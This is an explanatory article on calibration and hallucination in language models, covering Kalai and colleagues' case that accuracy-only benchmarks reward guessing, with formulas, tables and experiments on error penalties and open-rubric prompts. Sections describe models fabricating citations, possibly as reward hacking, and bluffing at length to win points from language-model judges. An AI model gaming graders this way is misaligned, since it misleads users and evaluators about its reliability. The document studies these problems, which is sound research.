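# Benchmarks and training rewards for calibrated language models: when publishing an evaluation changes behaviour

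## What calibration is, and how a test could affect a model

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The statistician Dawid required this match at every level of confidence, not only on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses his forecaster to explain calibration in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

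Calibration matters because language models hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that sound plausible and confident. A calibrated model would still make errors, but users could tell from its confidence which answers to check. Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, partly blame benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose changing the tests. This might change the models, or scores might stay low until developers also change what they reward in training. The outcome depends on how a published test affects a model.

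### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |

The model is calibrated in the middle group and overconfident in the other two. The usual summary, expected calibration error, weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

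Calibration error = 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.10

Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers sort the answers by confidence into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and then do the same calculation.

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes each answer separately, squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and averages the results:

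- 90% group: 30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 8.4
- 70% group: 28 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7² = 8.4
- 50% group: 20 × 0.5² = 5.0
- Brier score = 21.8 / 100 = 0.218

Lower is better on both measures. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p and the first term is zero.

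Calibration error and Brier score can disagree. If a model attached 64%, its overall accuracy, to all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero but its Brier score would be 0.230. That is worse than the score of the overconfident model in the table, because a constant confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for chance. If it kept its three groups and relabelled them 75%, 70% and 30%, it would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.201.

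### Three places where confidence shows

So far "confidence" has meant a number given with an answer. A language model has more than one such number, and one of its behaviours should depend on them.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves directly as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws 50 responses to each question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

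The model can also state its confidence as a percentage in the same response as its answer. This takes little extra compute, but the percentage is generated text like any other, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the token probabilities.

Finally, a model can abstain instead of answering, for example by replying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses L points, then an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3. Under that penalty, a model with the confidences in the table would score 30 − 3 × 10 = 0 points if it answered only its 90% group, and 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 if it answered everything. Its calibration error and Brier score would be the same in both cases.

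A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness alone, then measured its confidence both ways on the same kind of question. Its stated percentages did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the probabilities of its answer tokens reached 0.72. The two measures were about equally overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.36.

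Token probabilities are not necessarily a truer signal than stated confidence, because they depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding text. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated percentage's stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context reversed which signal had the lower calibration error. A claim that a model's token probabilities are well calibrated therefore means little without the prompt used to measure them.

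The choice to abstain can be inconsistent with both. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt that the penalty for an error was anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%. When the penalty was 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. When the researchers applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence themselves, its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. A model that always abstains also scores zero, and GPT-5-nano's calibration error on these questions was 0.48, so the improvement reflects the harm of constant answering more than the quality of the percentages.

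Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer link between confidence and behaviour. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The token probabilities from the first round, once rescaled to correct their overconfidence, predicted the abstentions in the second, and the model tended to abstain when its rescaled confidence was below about 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, they altered the internal activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. Their prompt offered abstention as a numbered option and advised that it is "better to be safe than sorry", which may account for some of the difference from Wang's result. The two studies also measure different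 things. A model can abstain on its least certain questions and still set the wrong cut-off for the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues did shift the cut-off with instructions, though with Gemma only after they had reworded the prompt.

For a benchmark designer the practical consequence is that a test of stated percentages may leave abstention where it was, and the reverse.

### How a model is made

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant.

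Pretraining tends to produce calibration even though calibration is not an explicit goal. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. If a model gave 70% probability to a class of answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would lower the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. The proof doesn't show that real training runs find all these improvements, but their experiments are consistent with that assumption. Base models that answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning, were nearly always well calibrated.

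Post-training uses other signals. Developers usually begin by fitting the model to example conversations. They may then have people compare pairs of responses and train the model towards the ones people prefer. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Neither human preference nor this reward explicitly measures calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews literature reporting that post-training significantly degrades the calibration a model has after pretraining.

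Finally, developers select among options throughout training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-on stages and 9 for post-training. To guide decisions about the base model, the team built a suite of benchmarks that let it test options on small models before training a large one. It ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. At one point it did two training runs in parallel, merged the results, and used evaluations to decide which version to keep. The headline results for the finished model cover 16 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge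 and chat, none of which measures calibration.

Commercial developers disclose less, but what they disclose looks similar. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it treats its evaluation sets as a proxy for how useful a candidate model will be, and that its own experts also do hands-on checks. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release and published the best, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

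### Three routes from a test to a model

Publishing a test does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A model released in March will respond to the same prompt in the same way in May, even if the test was published in April. The test can affect behaviour only if someone includes its scoring rule in the prompt, uses it to guide development decisions, or builds it into the training reward. Each of these would change the scores in a different way.

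A test could affect a model through the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. A question might explain that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If this works, scores should change immediately, even for models already in use, by an amount that depends on how well each model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. The gain should disappear when the prompt omits the rule. This is a serious limit because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

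A test can affect models through developers' choices, because developers can use its scores to decide which data, methods and versions to keep. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate two answers to each question and abstain unless they agreed. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who ranks versions by accuracy would discard the safeguard, while one who ranks them by net score would keep it. These choices don't change existing models. Any improvement comes in later releases, probably gradually, and depends on how much weight developers give the new score relative to the others they track. Developers also can't select a well-calibrated version if training never produced one.

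Part of any improvement from selection would be luck. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 variants raised the best score found by about 50 points on the leaderboard's scale, compared with no private testing. Differences between neighbours on a leaderboard can be small enough for this to matter. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* audited 394 adjacent rankings on one board, and only three were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Gains from selection should shrink on fresh questions.

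A developer can use the test's scoring formula as a training reward in reinforcement learning. This puts much stronger pressure on a model than selection does, because the algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of graded answers, whereas selection compares a limited number of candidates. Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the correctness reward, and calibration error on the kind of question they trained on was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the correctness-only reward. If a developer trains models this way, their calibration should improve suddenly and by a large amount, even when the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule. The gain should be largest in the output that the reward scores, which was the stated percentage in Damani and colleagues' experiment, and smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Publication supplies only the formula, so the effect depends on a developer choosing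 to train with it.

A score can also rise because the model knows more, independently of these routes. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 64 right has a net score of 0.28. If its successor also answers all 100 and gets 80 right, the net score rises to 0.60 with no change in how well confidence tracks accuracy. To credit a published test with an improvement, a reader therefore needs to see the abstention rate or the calibration error as well as the headline score, and to know whether the questions stated the rule.

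## Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A student who gets no marks for a blank and loses none for a mistake should always write something down. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models are in the same position, and *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leaves a model that makes false statements about facts it had no way to learn, and they prove this for a simplified setting. They also argue that these errors survive post-training because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. They prove that guessing raises scores on these tests, and they infer that this keeps models guessing.

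### Abstaining under binary grading

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both an error and an abstention. The proof that abstaining is never the best response takes four steps:

1. A model that abstains scores 0 for certain.
2. A model that gives an answer with probability p of being correct scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average.
3. The question has a finite number of plausible answers, and at least one of them is correct. The probabilities of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero.
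4. At least one answer has p above zero, and its expected score is higher than the score for abstaining.

Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing however unsure the model is. If a question asks for a birthday, at least one of the 365 possible dates has a 1/365 or better chance of being right. The same reasoning holds for models that can search the web, because a search sometimes finds nothing and a wrong guess still scores no worse than abstaining. It does not apply to questions whose listed correct answer is "I don't know". BBQ, a test of social bias, has many of these. One describes two people running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, although the text gives no way to tell.

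Guessing can have a large effect on rankings. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The first has an accuracy of 60% and makes no errors. The second makes 360 errors, but its accuracy is 64%, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, gives SimpleQA results for two real models that show a similar pattern. The net scores in the last column are calculated from its figures.

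| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the *Nature* article, o4-mini's lead in accuracy was wider, at 20.6% to 16.0%. The two models differ in more than how often they guess, so neither comparison isolates the effect of guessing.

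### Adding a penalty for errors

The classic remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Several of India's national entrance exams do this or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. With an error penalty of L, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L) follows from requiring this to be above zero:

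- p − (1 − p)L > 0
- p + pL > L
- p > L/(1 + L)

Now take a question on which the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7L.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of answering at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | Abstain |

For this question, any penalty above 3/7 of a point is enough to make abstaining the better choice. A test designer who starts from a threshold can find the penalty with L = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

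The designer can also leave errors at 0 and give t points for an abstention. With t = 0.75, the model in the example would score 0.30 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. The two schemes rank models identically, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts the second into the first.

The formula doesn't determine which penalty to use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any L above zero fits that order. Kalai and colleagues point out that the harm from an error depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

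The size of the penalty for a wrong answer, L, can decide which model scores higher. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong scores 60 points at L = 1 and −100 at L = 9. A more cautious model that gets 50 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 45 scores 45 at L = 1 and 5 at L = 9. If the test's penalty isn't disclosed, developers can't know which of these models to aim for. This is one reason for the open-rubric questions that Kalai and colleagues propose, which would also let a single model adjust its caution to the penalty.

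### How ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards as of mid-2025. Two of them combine other researchers' benchmarks. HELM Capabilities used five and the Open LLM Leaderboard used six, but three appear on both, so there are eight distinct benchmarks between them. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own benchmark.

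| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | HELM, Open LLM | Program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | Language model compares answer with reference | None |
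| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Language model applies a 10-point rubric | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied reasoning tasks | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, Level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | Language model compares answer with reference | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | Its own | Code change passes tests | None |
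| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Its own | Multiple choice, or language model compares answer with reference | None |

WildBench is the exception because it grades how helpful a response is and has no single right answer to check against. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore still score below a partly invented answer. This is an interpretation of the rubric, as Kalai and colleagues do not report testing how the WildBench grader scores abstentions.

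Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which can further increase the reward for bluffing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, so a model that bluffs at length may earn a full point for an error.

Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error for each model, and most models had errors above 70%. Its main ranking uses accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error would be a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

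The review supports the claim that the most visible benchmarks in 2025 gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The leaderboards' curators had chosen benchmarks partly for quality and wide use, so the ten in the review are a fair guide to what developers were watching. They may not represent all benchmarks, since HELM's full collection includes some, such as BBQ, that accept "I don't know".

The ten benchmarks also differ in how much factual guessing they could encourage. IFEval gives instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and a model can check its own text against most of these requirements. Binary scoring matters more on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, where a model often can't verify its answer.

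### Why rescore the existing tests

Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination tests to those built before 2025 would achieve little. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

They compare hallucination with the simpler fault of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that with one dedicated test, because dropping the word has no significant effect on other scores, but abstaining lowers them. Suppose a developer averages ten tests, and a version that abstains when unsure loses 4 points on each of nine accuracy tests but gains 30 points on one hallucination test. Its average still falls by 0.6 points, and the more accuracy tests the developer adds, the less the hallucination test counts.

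Rescoring with an error penalty of 1 removes the conflict. The careful model that knew 600 of 1,000 answers scores 0.60, while the model that guessed on the rest scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The guesser, which led by 4 points on accuracy alone, now trails by 32.

This reasoning depends on how developers combine their test results. If a company refused to release any model that failed a hallucination test, that test would matter however many accuracy benchmarks the company also used. The case for rescoring is strongest where developers compete on headline accuracy and treat everything else as secondary.

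OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however much models improve, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Better accuracy alone therefore won't eliminate hallucinations. On unanswerable questions, a test that gives credit only for correct answers still does not reward a model for saying it doesn't know.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because base models produce false statements before anyone has graded an answer. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to the difficulty of telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the base model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of classification mistakes. Models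 seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns that help them tell valid text from errors. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and if a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can't tell the true date from the other 364.

For facts of this kind they derive a lower bound on the error rate. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
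- The training data are N independent examples from the same distribution of questions that the model will face. They contain no errors, though some may say "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.

The central quantity is the singleton rate s, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with a probability of at least 99%:

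Error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between two totals for the responses to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off: their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, for the same reason that base models tend to be well calibrated.

For birthdays, each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If 20% of a billion training examples are one-off mentions, the second and third terms are about 0.005 each, and the model's error rate must be at least about 19%, less δ. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the singleton rate, leaves out these corrections, which matter for smaller datasets. With a million examples, the bound drops to about 8%.

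Kalai and colleagues prove the result in their supplement, and the main idea comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a collection of texts appear only once, about 20% of the next birthdays to appear will belong to people the texts have not mentioned. The share that appear only once, the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. The training data hold no clue to such a fact, so we can treat the correct date as if it were drawn after training. No sorting rule can then beat a coin toss on these facts, so its overall error rate is at least half the share of unseen facts. The first theorem allows us to double this figure, which gives roughly the singleton rate.

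The same supplement describes a simple learner that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It hallucinates because it imitates text whose writers usually knew the answer.

A model can lower the bound by abstaining more often than its training text does. If the text answers 90% of questions and a model always says "I don't know", the model makes no errors, but δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that a model trained not to hallucinate must be poorly calibrated. "Calibrated" here means close to the training data, as measured by δ. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can have a large δ, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that makes few errors and also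 states confidence levels that match how often it is right.

The theorem covers only one source of error. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The singleton rate does not explain this error. Models read text in tokens that can span several letters, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, answered correctly after spelling the word letter by letter. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data. The theory has more difficulty explaining invented references. Most publications are mentioned several times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The *Nature* article suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

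Rescoring every benchmark could only change how hard developers work after pretraining to make a model abstain. The next base model would still make up birthdays.

### Testing the causal claim

The proof shows which response has the highest expected score under binary grading, but a model doesn't choose a response for its expected score unless something in its development has pushed it to. OpenAI concedes in its summary that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations", but says that they set the wrong incentives. Evaluations affect hallucination through developers' choices, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strongly scores influence those choices or how much hallucination would remain if the scoring changed.

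Their own example suggests that the influence has limits. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of SimpleQA, and accepted slightly lower accuracy than its predecessor's on this well-known test in return for far fewer errors. This is weak evidence against the claim, since accuracy scores may still have slowed the change, and outsiders can't see which cautious versions OpenAI discarded.

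Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, regardless of incentives. One of their proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If they are right, better scoring could reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

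Kalai and colleagues had already answered earlier claims of this kind. They describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It is not very useful, but it never hallucinates. Their reply also applies to both proofs, because neither treats abstention as a separate outcome. In the first, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, and in the second the model can answer only yes or no. The proofs do establish that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. Mohsin and colleagues list benchmarks that reward confident fabrication among their four sources of hallucination, so the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

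A more serious rival explanation is that models learn to sound sure of themselves from the people who rate their responses during post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for judging how reliable a model seems to its users, reviews research showing that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. Training on such ratings could have this effect even if no benchmark existed, and rescoring the benchmarks would then leave one cause in place.

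Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closest to a direct test of whether rewards are responsible. He notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. To separate them, he wrote 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. He tested twelve openly available models from three families, at stages from the base model to the end of post-training, and registered his predictions in advance.

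Naboulsi found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a small model to compare responses by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counts citations without looking them up would therefore favour the models that invent them.

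These results fit the incentive account, but the most specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that, if rewards were the cause, post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, but the increase showed no such pattern. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect he had registered. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still did not appear.

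Another, simpler explanation for the rise is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that tries to supply the citations it was asked for has more chances to invent one than a base model that ignores the request. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi's verdict on whether that happened here is "possibly, but not proven", and he adds that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

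## What telling a model the scoring rule changes

Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric questions, which state the scoring rule. These can help only if models act on the rule. Researchers can test this without retraining, by comparing how models already in use answer questions with the rule and without it (closed-rubric questions).

### The experiment on four frontier models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions both as written and with an added line stating the scoring rule. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, the instruction was to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below 50%, and an abstention would count as 50% correct. Both figures were 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. For a penalty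 of 0, the instruction was never to abstain and to make a best guess.

The prompts described a reward for abstaining, while the published scores use the equivalent penalty scale. A small trial with penalties stated in the prompt gave similar results.

They also ran every condition with the consistency check described earlier, in which the model judged whether two of its own answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. When the rule forbade abstaining, it picked the better of the two instead.

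| Model | Consistency check | No rule, L = 0 | No rule, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
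| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Scores at L = 0 are accuracies and scores at L = 1 are net scores. The four models ran on default settings, without tuning or adjustment for cost, so the table does not rank them fairly. The comparison between rows with and without the check is much better controlled because both rows use the same pairs of answers. All sixteen differences are statistically significant.

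The check lowers every model's score by 3 to 13 points under ordinary accuracy scoring, but raises every score when the question states the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such safeguards, whereas accuracy scoring discourages their use.

The penalty provides much of the reason to adopt the check even when the question doesn't mention it. At L = 1 the check adds between 0.07 and 0.23 when the question doesn't mention scoring, and between 0.03 and 0.12 when the rule is included. A developer who only changed the marking would therefore have at least as strong a reason to adopt the check as one who also stated the rule. Stating the rule helps most at L = 0, where it lets a cautious system guess without losing accuracy. In this experiment the researchers made that switch themselves by using a different prompt, but a developer would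 have to build a system that reads the rule and switches procedure.

### How much of the loss the stated rule removes

When no rule was stated, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and had a net score of 0.05, so 44% of its answers were wrong. Abstaining only on the questions it got wrong would have raised its net score to 0.49. Stating the rule raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18, a gain of 0.13 out of a possible 0.44, or about 30%. The table below repeats this calculation for all four models. The percentages are calculated from the rounded scores above and do not appear in the *Nature* article.

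| Model | Lost to wrong answers | Recovered by the rule | Recovered by the check | Recovered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.28 | 11% | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 30% | 52% | 57% |
| Grok 4 | 0.47 | 43% | 40% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 23% | 23% | 33% |

Rounding matters most for Gemini, whose 11% could be anything from about 7% to 15%.

No model could realistically recover 100%. At L = 1 a model that is 60% sure should answer, and if it is calibrated, 40% of such answers will be wrong. The calculation also slightly overstates Claude's recovery. Claude abstained on about a third of the questions when no rule was stated, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the stated rule favoured guessing. If 0.46 is the highest accuracy it can reach, stating the rule recovered 18% of the gap.

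The consistency check is a more realistic standard than perfection because it uses only the model's own answers. For Gemini and GPT-5, it recovered far more than stating the rule did. Their repeated answers therefore contained information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, and stating the rule led them to act on only part of it. For Grok and Claude, stating the rule did about as well as the check, with one response per question instead of three.

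### Penalties of 3 and 9

The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

A score above zero requires more than 75% of the attempted answers to be correct at L = 3, and more than 90% at L = 9. With no rule stated, Gemini got about 71 questions in 100 right and 28 wrong, so abstaining on just 5 of those errors would have put it above zero at L = 3. When told that only answers with more than 75% confidence were worth giving, it still scored below zero.

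The check shows how much better Gemini could have done. When the questions came with no scoring rule, about 61% of its checked answers were right and 9% were wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, those answers would score 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34. GPT-5's would score almost exactly zero, and Grok's and Claude's scores would still be negative.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A model could also get the same scores if it estimated its chances of being right reasonably well but failed to compare that estimate with the threshold.

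### Abstention that switches off on request

Kalai and colleagues also repeated their comparison of the cautious GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini, this time adding the line that forbids abstaining.

| Model | Rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
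| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Adding one line that told the models to guess reversed the ranking. GPT-5-mini had scored low on accuracy because it was cautious, not because it knew less. A developer doesn't have to remove that caution for a model to do well on an accuracy test that tells models to guess.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen fairly well which questions to decline. When it had to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The 9% and 43% are calculated from the table.

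However, the line only required a cautious model to stop abstaining, which is the easier change because the model doesn't have to judge any particular question. Under a penalty of 3, a model has to judge how likely each of its answers is to be right and withhold those below the correct threshold.

### Whether abstention tracks the stakes in other studies

The clearest negative result comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). The models answered almost everything, even at penalties of up to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, hardly changed how often they abstained.

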